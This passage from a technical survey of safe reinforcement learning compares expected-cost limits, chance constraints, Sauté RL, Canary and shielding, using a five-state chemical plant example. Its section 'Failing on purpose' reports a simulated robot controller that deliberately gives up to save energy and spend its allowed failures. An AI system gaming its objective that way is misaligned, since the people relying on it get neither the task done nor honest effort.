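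In the navigation tasks, EVO's average cost quickly fell below the limit and stayed there. In the speed tasks, it was below the limit throughout training. CPO exceeded the limit in one of the goal tasks, and WCSAC did so in two tasks. Gao and colleagues report violation rates only as part of a score, which they calculate by dividing the average return by the share of episodes that broke the limit (plus a small constant) and then normalising the result. EVO scored between 0.213 and 0.275, and CPO between 0.132 and 0.186. EVO had the best score in seven tasks and lost narrowly to Saute in the eighth.

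These results suggest that the fitted margin is a sensible way to keep average cost down. They provide little evidence about rare disasters, because an extreme episode in these tasks is just one with many unsafe steps.

The guarantee is also narrower than the paper's phrase "zero-constraint violation" suggests. Gao and colleagues prove that the *mean* cost of the updated policy stays within the limit if the margin is large enough to offset the slack in CPO's bound. That slack can exceed 1,000 at common settings, and a margin that large would use up the whole limit of 25. A second theorem bounds the probability of exceeding the limit, but it assumes that the fitted curve is correct.

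The fit is open to doubt, partly because the theory applies to high thresholds and EVO uses the mean as its threshold. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the curve can fit badly when extreme values are close to normal ones, and suggest transforming the data to spread them apart. They also fit it to as few as 10 or 20 samples. To get more, they reuse costs from earlier policies, multiplying each by the ratio of the new action probability to the old. This gives the right mean but distorts the sizes that the curve is supposed to describe, since a cost of 1,000 becomes 500 if the action is now half as likely.

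### Extending the curve to events nobody has seen

Suppose a policy spills product in one episode in a hundred, and the designers want to know the loss it exceeds once in a million episodes. They fit a Pareto curve to the spills and get a scale of 10 units. If the shape is 0, which gives an exponential curve, that loss is about 92 units. If the shape is 0.5, it is about 2,000 units, and if the shape is 1, about 100,000. With only twenty spills to fit, the designers could hardly tell which shape is right.

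Data on more spills would narrow this range but would not show whether the tank can rupture. The theory assumes that all the values come from one distribution whose tail continues smoothly past the data. That is reasonable if the extreme event is a larger version of the events in the sample. But a rupture has a different cause from a spill, and the loss depends on the tank and what is near it.

Extrapolation is easier to defend when the catastrophe is an extreme value of something the plant already measures. Suppose the tank bursts at 40 bar and pressure often peaks between 20 and 30. If the same process drives both ordinary and extreme peaks, designers can fit a curve to the peaks and estimate how often pressure will reach 40. They would need to refit it whenever training changed the policy, and the curve would not hold above 35 bar if a relief valve opened there. But if the tank ruptures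 because the controller opens the wrong valve at normal pressure, the recorded peaks give no information about how often that will happen.

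## Limits on the probability of failure

If a harm can't be undone, what matters most is whether it ever happens. A chance constraint limits the probability of that directly:

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(s_t\in\mathcal C\ \text{for some } t\le T\big)\ \le\ \delta,$$

where 𝒞 is the set of catastrophic states, T is the last step of the episode and δ is the permitted probability.

Limiting the probability of failure avoids several problems with expected cost. Nobody has to estimate how bad a rupture would be, because δ limits the probability that one occurs. A rupture at step 1,000 counts as much as one at step 1. Extra safety in one episode also cannot offset a rupture in another, whereas in Safe RLHF harmless responses can offset harmful ones.

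### Risk per step and risk per episode

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, distinguish joint chance constraints, which cover a whole run, from individual ones, which cover only the next state. The same number means very different things in the two forms. If the plant's controller has a one-in-a-thousand risk of rupturing the tank at each of 1,000 steps, and the steps are independent, its risk per episode is

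$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63.$$

Holding the risk per episode to one in a million would require a risk per step of about one in a billion.

If failures at different steps are not independent, the risk per step is an even weaker guide to the risk per episode. Suppose each episode lasts a thousand steps, the pressure is too high with probability one in a thousand at each step, and the controller can bring it down again. The share of episodes with any high reading could be as low as one in a thousand, if the high readings fill whole episodes, or as high as 100%, if every episode has exactly one.

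By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one failure is always at most the sum of the probabilities of failure at each step. Designers have long used this to split a limit for a whole run into limits for single steps. This is safe, but it can be too strict, as Cordiano and colleagues note. When the high readings all fall in the same episodes, the sum is 1 although the true risk is 0.001.

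### Value at risk and the definition of failure

Designers can also define failure as a total loss Z above some threshold ℓ. Value at risk is the smallest threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most ε, so

$$\Pr(Z>\ell)\le\varepsilon\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(Z)\le\ell.$$

The choice of ℓ decides which of the plant's two policies looks safer:

| Failure means a loss above | Trusted policy (ruptures) fails | Leaky policy (spills) fails |
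|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 50 units | 1 in 1,000,000 | Never |

With a threshold of 5 units, the policy that ruptures tanks looks 10,000 times safer than the leaky policy, but with a threshold of 50, only the leaky policy is free of failures. Any threshold from 10 units to just under 100,000 ranks the leaky policy as safer, so choosing a threshold is easy at this plant. It is harder where losses of every size occur, because a loss just below the threshold counts as a success.

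Comparing values at risk at a fixed tail fraction can also give the wrong ranking. At a tail fraction of 0.1%, ruptures are too rare to affect the value at risk, which is 0 for the trusted policy and 10 for the leaky one. The ranking reverses only at tail fractions below one in a million, where the trusted policy's value at risk is 100,000. CVaR ranks the two policies correctly even at 0.1%.

### How the common limits relate

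Wachi and colleagues set out seven common ways to write a safety limit. In the table, c_t is the non-negative cost at step t, and ξ is the limit.

| Limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ ξ |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γ^t · (1 if unsafe at t, else 0)] ≤ ξ |
| Joint chance constraint | Pr(unsafe at any step) ≤ ξ |
| Expected cost at each step | E[c_t] ≤ ξ_t for every t |
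| Total cost, with probability one | Pr(Σ γ^t c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 |
| Cost at each step, with probability one | Pr(c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t |
| The same, with a limit that changes over time | Pr(c_t ≤ ξ_t) = 1 for every t |

One problem can be transformed into another if exactly the same policies satisfy both. A limit on visits to unsafe states becomes a limit on total cost if each visit costs 1. A limit on total cost in turn becomes a limit on the expected cost at each step, set by the remaining budget. Because costs are never negative, an agent stays within its total budget exactly when no step costs more than what is left, and taking expectations turns this into a condition on each step's mean cost. The limit on expected cost at each step is therefore the most general of the limits on averages in the table.

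Without the expectations, the same argument turns a probability-one limit on total cost into a time-varying limit on each step. This per-step limit is the most general of the probability-one limits.

These results are inconvenient to apply because the limit at each step depends on how much of the overall limit the policy has already used. Designers therefore can't set the limits in advance and use an algorithm that requires fixed numbers.

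The joint chance constraint has only a conservative approximation. Every policy that satisfies the approximation also satisfies the original constraint, but some policies that satisfy the original may be excluded. The approximation is Ono and colleagues' limit on the undiscounted expected number of unsafe steps.

The survey has no theorem connecting the averages to the probability-one limits. Wagner and colleagues' limit of zero on expected cost does connect them.

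### Why chance constraints are hard to optimise

A limit on expected cost depends only on the occupancy measure, so a linear program can handle it. The probability of exceeding a budget depends on how the cost is spread over episodes. Suppose one policy incurs a cost of 10 in every episode, and another incurs 100 in one episode in ten and nothing in the rest. They can have the same occupancy measure, but with a budget of 50, the first never fails and the second fails in a tenth of its episodes. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, add that the set of acceptable policies is generally nonconvex, so an algorithm can get stuck at a policy that is only locally best.

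The best action can also depend on what has already happened. *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives a ten-step example in which the agent repeatedly chooses whether to risk cost for reward, with a cost limit of 15. When the limit applies to the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes, the best policy earns 13.93 if it takes account of the cost already incurred and 9.40 if it doesn't. When the limit applies to the ordinary mean, both policies earn 15.

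The usual remedy is to add the missing history to the state. For a joint chance constraint, Cordiano and colleagues add a flag that records whether the system has failed yet, so that they can assign a cost of 1 to the first failure and 0 to any later ones. This turns the constraint into an ordinary limit on expected cost without needing Boole's inequality.

A catastrophic state doesn't need the flag to record that the agent entered it, because the agent never leaves. If failure is permanent, the final state shows whether the run was safe, a fact that Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) use in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. For a listed catastrophe, a chance constraint is therefore mathematically no harder than a limit on expected cost, and the difficulty is learning from failures that rarely occur.

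For limits on total cost, Lu and Yi track the remaining budget. They work backwards from the end of the run, calculating the probability of failure for each combination of state, remaining budget and time. They round costs up and the budget down, so the rounding can only overstate the risk. They then use the same samples of the environment to check every candidate policy.

The number of samples the guarantee requires grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the margin by which a comparison policy stays below the permitted failure probability. If that probability is one in a million, ρ can't be larger than one in a million, so 1/ρ² is at least a trillion. The guarantee also assumes that another program can find the best policy among those that pass the check.

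Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated power network with a battery, using a chance constraint that allowed excessive line overload in up to 15% of runs. They compared it with a limit on expected overload strict enough to guarantee the same 15% bound. The expected-overload limit excluded the best policy but reduced the return by only 0.2%, from 4.464 to 4.455. However, it needed much more data. With 1,500 samples for each state-action pair, the chance-constrained method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, while the expected-overload method returned none with up to 10,000.

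### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, aim to keep every episode within a cost budget d with probability one. They add the remaining budget z to the state, starting from d:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d.$$

Dividing by the discount factor rescales the budget so that the agent can subtract each new cost without discounting it. Here the agent minimises a task cost, which works like a negative reward. This cost is unchanged while z is at least zero and becomes infinite once z is negative. Any policy with a finite expected task cost must therefore stay within the budget with probability one.

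The change affects only the environment, so it works with any standard algorithm. A trained policy can also adapt to a new budget if it was trained on a range of budgets.

A computer can't train on infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues used a fixed penalty for each step over budget, for example 200 where ordinary task costs lay between 0 and 1. With a finite penalty, training can favour a policy that risks failure if the risk reduces other costs enough. A one-in-a-million chance of a failure lasting all 1,000 steps of an episode would add only 0.2 to the expected task cost, so any larger saving would outweigh it. Raising the penalty to 10,000 or more produced new outliers, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

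Each method was used to train five policies, and each policy was run 100 times in most tests. In a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, the Sauté versions of three algorithms stayed within budget in every run, while CPO and the methods with Lagrange multipliers sometimes exceeded it. In a double-pendulum task, the methods that limit mean cost produced policies that favoured safety from some starting positions and the task from others, so they met the limit on average even though some runs far exceeded it. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté runs also exceeded the budget.

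Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe with probability one. The 500 runs without a failure do not establish this, since a policy that fails on average once in 200 runs could produce the same result. The method also does not prevent failures during training.

### Canary

If a policy learns only from whether each episode failed, rare failures give it almost nothing to learn from. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces Canary, a 2026 method for limiting value at risk that uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost instead. For any distribution with μ below ℓ, Cantelli's inequality says that

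$$\Pr(Z\ge \ell)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}.$$

Canary requires the right-hand side to be at most ε and trains the policy with a version of CPO. Every episode with some cost helps estimate μ and σ, including the many that stay below the threshold.

Canary was tested on three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot reaches targets among hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a grid while avoiding icy tiles. At most 2% of episodes were allowed to exceed the cost threshold. The table gives the percentage that did, averaged over the second half of training and over 30 runs.

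| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (PPO) | 69.4 | 51.2 | 30.8 |
| CPO, with a cost of 1 for each failed episode | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| CVaR limit with a Lagrange multiplier (CPPO) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 35.4 |
| CVaR limit with CPO | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Canary | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Only Canary's average was clearly below 2% in all three tasks, and 82 of its 90 runs met the limit. But it often earned much less reward, such as 81 in EcoAnt, against 203 for CPO, and 4.0 in PointGoal, against 12.1. Part of this loss comes from Cantelli's inequality, which must hold even for the worst distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. One might accept that loss because, as the paper shows, a normal distribution fitted to Canary's results in EcoAnt would have put the failure rate about two million times too low.

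Canary's advantage depends on costs being common. At the plant, the trusted policy has a mean loss of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 100, so for a loss of 100,000 the inequality gives a probability of one in a million, which is exactly right. But the standard deviation comes entirely from ruptures, so a batch without a rupture gives an estimate of zero for it, as it does for CVaR. According to the paper, Canary's stability requires frequent costs. Canary should therefore work much better for a battery that gradually runs down than for a tank that ruptures without warning.

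### Failing on purpose

A chance constraint permits a certain share of failures, whatever their cause. If failed episodes have a low cost, the best policy may fail deliberately. Schmid and colleagues show this with a simulated robot that must move past obstacles to a target with as little movement as possible and succeed at least 60% of the time. The standard controller often "gives up" and stays near the start, which saves energy and uses up the permitted failures. In one environment, its failed runs had a mean cost of 0.73, compared with 9.21 for its successful runs.

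Schmid and colleagues argue that counting the cost of failed runs makes no sense when failure is irreversible, just as an airline shouldn't count the fuel it saves when a plane crashes. Their alternative minimises the cost of successful runs only. In the same environment, the mean cost of successful runs fell to 7.04. The mean cost of failed runs was 4.10, because most of them were now real attempts that went wrong.

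If the score counted every safe run and ignored every unsafe one, a controller in the middle of a poorly scoring run could improve its overall score by crashing. Schmid and colleagues therefore also let the controller drop poorly scoring safe runs from the score, but dropped runs don't count towards the required success rate.

At the plant, a rupture stops production, so an agent that earns reward for product would normally avoid one. The incentive to fail appears if the agent pays for energy at every step and a rupture ends those payments.

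### Limiting the damage once failure has happened

A chance constraint gives an agent no reason to limit the damage after a failure, even if the agent never fails on purpose. Suppose an episode fails when the column's pressure exceeds 40 bar. After that, the episode counts as a failure whether the controller shuts the column down or runs it hotter.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues offer a remedy in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*. Their agent receives no penalty while its total cost is within budget. When the total first exceeds the budget, the agent receives a penalty proportional to its whole cost so far. It is then penalised for every further unit of cost, which gives it a reason to stop the damage. They prove that a large enough penalty weight yields a policy that meets a given chance constraint, and that a slightly different penalty corresponds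 to a limit on the mean excess over the budget.

A chance constraint also treats all losses above the threshold alike. The owners could set several thresholds, for example by requiring that at most 2% of episodes lose more than 5 units and at most one in ten million lose more than 1,000. The leaky policy meets both limits, but the trusted policy fails the second. All losses above the highest threshold would still count the same.

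Adding a CVaR limit deals with this. A CVaR limit of d at a tail fraction of α also implies a chance constraint, because at most a fraction α of episodes can then lose more than d. The combination seems better than either limit alone when designers can roughly estimate the loss. If they can't, only the chance constraint still works. Jiang and colleagues extend their method to such combinations, such as an expected-cost limit on one kind of harm and a CVaR limit on another.

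### When certainty is impossible

Limits that hold with probability one remove the need to choose how much failure to permit, but they can reduce the agent's reward. In a small example from Jiang and colleagues, one route earns a reward of 3 and stays within budget, while two others earn 8 and exceed it. A probability-one limit allows only the first route. A limit on expected cost lets the agent take the others a fifth of the time, which raises its mean reward to 4.

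Such limits can also make policies hard to compute. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that finding the best policy that never exceeds a budget is NP-complete, even with one state and two actions, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The knapsack problem is a special case, in which the agent takes or leaves an item at each step, with the item's value as the reward and its weight as the cost. With two budgets, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an efficient algorithm for finding policies close to the best under limits of this kind and others.

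No algorithm can rule out failure if chance alone can cause it. In Schmid and colleagues' simulation, a normally distributed disturbance pushes the robot at every step. Large pushes are unlikely, but a push of any size is possible, so the robot can end up in an obstacle from anywhere, and no controller can succeed with probability one. Sootla and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply in such a case because it assumes that some policy has a finite cost. If every policy has an infinite cost, their method ranks careful and reckless policies equally. The finite penalty used in practice can still distinguish them, but it no longer approximates a guarantee.

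A limit above zero is easier to meet, but it may also be impossible over an unlimited run. If the risk of failure at every step is at least some fixed positive number, however small, the system will eventually fail with probability one. Cordiano and colleagues show that the probability of a first failure at step t must shrink fast enough for the sum over all steps to stay within the limit. For example, a risk that starts at 0.05% and halves at every step adds up to 0.1%. The risk can shrink fast enough even with disturbances of unlimited size, if they weaken over time or as the system settles. At a plant where the disturbances never weaken and any one of them could be large enough to rupture the tank, designers can only limit the risk over a stated period.

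## Shields that block actions before harm

A chance constraint permits a catastrophe at some set rate, and training has to estimate the actual rate from failures that hardly ever occur. A shield instead checks each action against a model of the environment before the agent carries it out. It blocks the action if, in the model, the action could lead to a listed failure that later actions could not rule out. The probability of that failure within the model makes no difference, so the shield blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it just as it blocks one with an even chance.

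### Working backwards from a rupture

Suppose the chemical plant has only five states. At each step the controller either runs the column hot or opens a vent, and the tank bursts at 40 bar.

| State | Pressure | Next state if it runs hot | Next state if it vents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Normal | 20 bar | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2. Raised | 28 bar | 2, or 3 one time in a million | 1 |
| 3. High | 34 bar | 4 | 2, or 4 one time in ten |
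| 4. Critical | 38 bar | 5 | 5 |
| 5. Ruptured | 42 bar as it bursts | 5 | 5 |

To find the states from which the controller can always stay safe, start with every state except the rupture and remove those that offer no safe action:

1. From state 4, both actions lead to a rupture, so state 4 goes. States 1, 2 and 3 remain.
2. From state 3, running hot leads to state 4 and venting may do so too, so state 3 goes. States 1 and 2 remain.
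3. From state 2, venting leads to state 1, and from state 1 it leads back to state 1. Both stay, and the calculation ends.

The shield allows any action that is certain to lead to state 1 or 2. It therefore allows both actions in state 1 but only venting in state 2. If the controller ran hot in state 2, the tank could rupture three steps later, and no action from the next step onwards could rule that out. An alarm set at 35 bar would sound only in state 4, when a rupture is already certain.

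### From a written rule to a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method to reinforcement learning. Designers first write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events, with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". In one example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each time the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

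Next, the designers build an abstraction, a simplified model of everything the environment might do. In this model, the open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. The model contains no probabilities and omits the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn to minimise but which doesn't affect safety.

A program then combines the rule and the abstraction into a game with 602 states. One player chooses the agent's actions and the other chooses how the environment responds. Solving the game means using the same kind of backward calculation as in the five-state plant to find the states from which the first player can keep to the rule forever, whatever the second does. The resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres.

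The shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or it can let the agent choose an action and replace that action if it is unsafe. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe ones.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no run consistent with the abstraction breaks the rule. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did next. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so, unlike Sauté RL's, it holds from the first step of training.

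### Why control theory uses the peak

Control engineers use related tools for continuous quantities such as pressure and speed. One is the reachability value function. Let g(s) be the pressure in state s, and let V(s) be the lowest peak pressure that the controller can guarantee from s onwards. To calculate it, start with V equal to g and repeat

$$V(s)\ \leftarrow\ \max\Big(g(s),\ \min_a\ \max_{s'}V(s')\Big)$$

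until nothing changes, where s′ ranges over every state that can follow action a. In the five-state plant, V is 20 bar in state 1, 28 in state 2 and 42 in the other three. The states with a value below 40 are the same two that the backward calculation kept.

The formula uses the peak pressure because a burst is permanent. One step at 42 bar among 999 at 20 bar would barely change a mean or a sum, and discounting would give less weight to a late burst. The peak is 42 bar regardless of when that step occurs or how many others are at 20 bar.

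The maximum over next states matters just as much. If an engineer replaced it with an average, the one-in-a-million move from state 2 to state 3 would raise the value of running hot in state 2 only slightly above 28 bar, and the controller would be allowed to do it. A method that takes the worst value over time but averages over possible next states can therefore still miss a rare rupture.

A feasibility function is any function whose sign shows whether some policy can keep the agent safe from a given state. For Ma and colleagues' car, which can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared, one such function is

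$$f(x,v)=x-\frac{v^2}{10},$$

where x is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v the speed in metres per second. It turns negative as soon as the car can no longer stop in time, long before a crash.

A barrier function h is at least zero in a chosen set of safe states and negative outside it. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, give the standard condition on how fast it may fall:

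$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\alpha\big(h\big),$$

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The safety margin may shrink, but only slowly once it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. A system that starts in the safe set and obeys this condition never leaves it.

Finding a valid h is the hard part. For the plant, 30 minus the pressure works because it is positive only in states 1 and 2. The more obvious choice, 40 minus the pressure, fails because it is still 6 in state 3, where the controller can no longer guarantee safety. A barrier function may cover fewer states than the reachability value, but engineers can sometimes verify one with algebra when there are too many states to list.

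### Shields that allow some risk

The five-state shield can sacrifice a lot of production to prevent a small expected loss. Suppose running hot earns one extra unit of product per step. In state 2, it leads to a rupture with a probability of one in ten million, provided the controller vents as soon as it reaches state 3. If a rupture destroys 100,000 units, the expected loss is 0.01 units per step, a hundredth of the gain. Classical shields block every such action, and Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that this can rule out most of what an agent might do.

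Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a shield that allows some risk. For each action a, a program calculates p(a), the lowest probability of failure that any later choices could achieve. If p* is the smallest of these values in the current state, the shield allows a when

$$\delta\,p(a)\ \le\ p^{*}.$$

At δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at δ = 0 all actions pass. In state 2 of the plant, venting carries no risk, so p* is zero and any δ above zero blocks running hot. A δ between 0 and 1 allows more than the safest actions only in states where every action carries some risk.

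A shield can limit the risk of each choice without limiting the total risk. With δ = 0.5 in Jansen and colleagues' shield, each choice can double the lowest achievable risk, so twenty in a row could raise it from one in a million to near certainty. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may cause a failure with high probability. They considered a stricter shield that assumes the worst later choices, but it might leave the agent with no allowed action.

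They tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze and must avoid ghosts. The shield looked ten steps ahead, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned in smaller mazes. These are the results over 300 training episodes:

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Mean score, no shield | Mean score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
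| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

The shield helped a great deal with one or two ghosts. With three or four, it still raised the score, but ten steps were not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The last chance to escape probably often came more than ten steps before capture.

Jansen and colleagues also suggest loosening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress. That may be reasonable in Pac-Man, but it seems a bad idea when the shield is there to prevent a rupture at a plant, because making no progress may be the best safe option.

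Heck and colleagues show that a shield may be unable to enforce a limit on total risk without also interfering with policies that meet it. Suppose chance sends each run to one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a risky action that always causes a failure, and the permitted failure probability is 50%. A policy that takes the risky action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. A shield must block at least one of the risky actions to stop the second policy, and it then interferes with a policy that takes only that action. This happens because whether an action is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in the room it didn't enter.

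When the permitted probability is zero, the problem disappears and a classical shield is both safe and as permissive as possible. For positive limits, Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken. It always stays within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more actions than a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it can exceed the limit. They also build shields from records of past behaviour, allowing each additional action only after checking that the total risk stays within the limit. These shields were safe and much more permissive than the pessimistic shield, though they can need many records.

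If the plant's owners accepted at most one rupture in a million episodes, the plant could run hot in state 2 for about ten steps per episode. A shield that enforced this limit would have to count these steps, because the plant is in the same state at the eleventh step as at the first.

### A shield that limits expected cost

Classical shields need a model of the environment. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a shield that learns from experience instead. The agent carries a budget for its expected future cost. In each state, the policy proposes a probability and a share of the budget for each action. A neural network, the backup critic, estimates the lowest future cost achievable after each action, and the action's share must be at least that large. If the average share exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the action that the critic rates safest, with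 just enough probability to bring the average down to the budget.

Suppose one action costs 1, another costs nothing, and the budget is 0.5. If the policy always picks the costly action, the shield lets it through half the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use an example like this to argue for their shield, since a classical shield would block the costly action and lose its reward. But if the costly action ruptures a tank, their shield allows a rupture in half of all episodes.

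The guarantee is that the expected discounted cost satisfies

$$J_C\ \le\ x_0+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where x₀ is the starting budget and Δ is the critic's largest error for any state and action. ProSh therefore offers the same kind of guarantee as a limit on expected cost, and calling a method a shield doesn't settle what it guarantees. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra term is 200Δ. If a rupture costs 1 and the budget is one in a million, the critic's largest error would have to be below five in a billion just to keep the extra term smaller than the budget. A critic that has never seen a rupture could be wrong by nearly 1 in the state just before one.

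The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with three training runs per method. In two tasks, a running robot had to stay under a speed limit. In two others, a robot had to circle an area without crossing its boundary, and in the last two, it had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The cost limit was 5 in the goal tasks and 10 in the others. ProSh's cost stayed below the limit throughout training in the speed tasks and after a few steps in the circling tasks. The researchers classed ProSh as unsafe in one goal task, although its average cost was below the limit. In the other goal task, its cost exceeded the limit only when they added the standard deviation between runs.

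CPO broke the limit at some point in all six tasks. Sauté stayed within the limit but earned very little in the goal tasks. Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026) conclude in *ProSh*, a short conference version, that their method offers the best trade-off between safety and performance in these tasks. That seems fair for average cost, which is what the experiments measure.

### Shielding when the dynamics change

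A robot's friction or weight may change between episodes, which would make a fixed model of its dynamics wrong. Kwon and colleagues' adaptive shield therefore re-estimates the dynamics from the robot's recent movements. It samples several actions from the policy, predicts the state each would lead to, and subtracts a margin for prediction error from that state's distance to the nearest hazard. It then chooses among the actions whose remaining distance is large enough, or takes the best available if none qualifies. Adaptive conformal prediction sets the margin from recent errors so that about 98% of new errors should be smaller. The shield has no such margin during the first 100 steps of each episode, while it collects those errors.

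The theorem bounds the long-run share of unsafe steps by

$$\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where δ is the failure rate of the margin, here 2%, and ε̄ is the share of steps at which no action qualifies. Even if a safe action always exists, this allows 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000.

The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors grow the further ahead it looks. This suits a small robot that can turn away from a hazard at the last moment, but it would fail at the five-state plant. Running hot in state 2 leads to at most 34 bar after one step and 38 after two, so the shield would allow it. By the time a two-step prediction showed 42 bar, the plant would already be in state 3.

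Kwon and colleagues tested two kinds of robot on four tasks each, varying gravity, friction, mass and other properties between episodes. They combined the shield, which chose among 20 sampled actions, with an extra training term that steers the policy away from actions with high long-term cost. The table gives the share of steps that broke the safety rule. The baseline is PPO-Lag, a method that uses a Lagrange multiplier.

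| Task | PPO-Lag | With extra training term | With term and shield | Return, PPO-Lag | Return, term and shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 3.35% | 2.79% | 2.75% | 18.20 | 17.10 |
| Point robot, button | 2.94% | 2.44% | 2.67% | 10.83 | 8.84 |
| Point robot, push | 1.15% | 0.59% | 0.82% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Point robot, circle | 13.38% | 2.15% | 2.03% | 30.90 | 28.83 |
| Car, goal | 3.36% | 3.60% | 3.43% | 15.85 | 15.97 |
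| Car, button | 3.58% | 3.78% | 2.64% | 8.62 | 7.56 |
| Car, push | 1.14% | 0.99% | 1.22% | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Car, circle | 2.57% | 1.74% | 0.93% | 11.48 | 10.33 |

The largest improvement, in the point robot's circle task, came almost entirely from the training term. Adding the shield clearly helped in two of the car's tasks, but elsewhere made little difference or slightly increased violations. The number of sampled actions had no consistent effect. With a different baseline, RCPO, combining the training term and the shield reduced violations in seven of the eight tasks with 50 sampled actions, but in only two with 20. The baselines had an advantage because they received the hidden properties of each episode.

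### Wrong models and faulty gauges

A classical shield's guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the game counts as won once the environment departs from the abstraction, and the shield guarantees nothing after that. If the water tank's inflow could reach 2.5 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres could raise the level to 100.5 litres and flood the floor.

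Designers can respond by widening the abstraction to allow for an inflow of up to 3 litres per second. The shield then blocks opening above 90 litres instead of 93. This restricts the agent only slightly more and covers every inflow in the wider range, however unlikely.

Rare moves are the most likely to be missing from the model. If designers build the five-state model from a few thousand observations, it will almost certainly lack the move from state 2 to state 3, and the shield will then allow running hot in state 2. But designers don't have to rely on observations. An engineer who understands the column can include a pressure surge that nobody has seen, without knowing its probability.

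*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for shielding an agent when the probabilities are unknown. As the agent explores, the method estimates a range for the probability of each move and recalculates the shield. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the permitted risk is 20%. A robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. The robust shield is safer but may stop the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range.

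The method still requires designers to know which moves are possible. A classical shield needs only that information, so the method's advantage is for designers who want to permit some risk. Even then, its shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken, and if no action meets the limit, it allows actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one available.

A shield can also fail because a sensor gives the wrong state. If the plant's pressure gauge can be off by 5 bar, a reading of 24 could mean state 1 or state 2. The shield can handle this by allowing only actions that are safe in both, so it would block running hot. This works only if the designers know how large the error can be, and it would fail if the gauge were stuck at 20 bar. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield for noisy sensors that uses the readings to estimate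 how safe each action is, then shifts the policy towards safer actions instead of rejecting any outright. This handles uncertainty better, but an action that looks dangerous without being certain to be so may still have some probability of being chosen.

All these methods also need someone to have listed the failure.

### The size of the safe set and the price of safety

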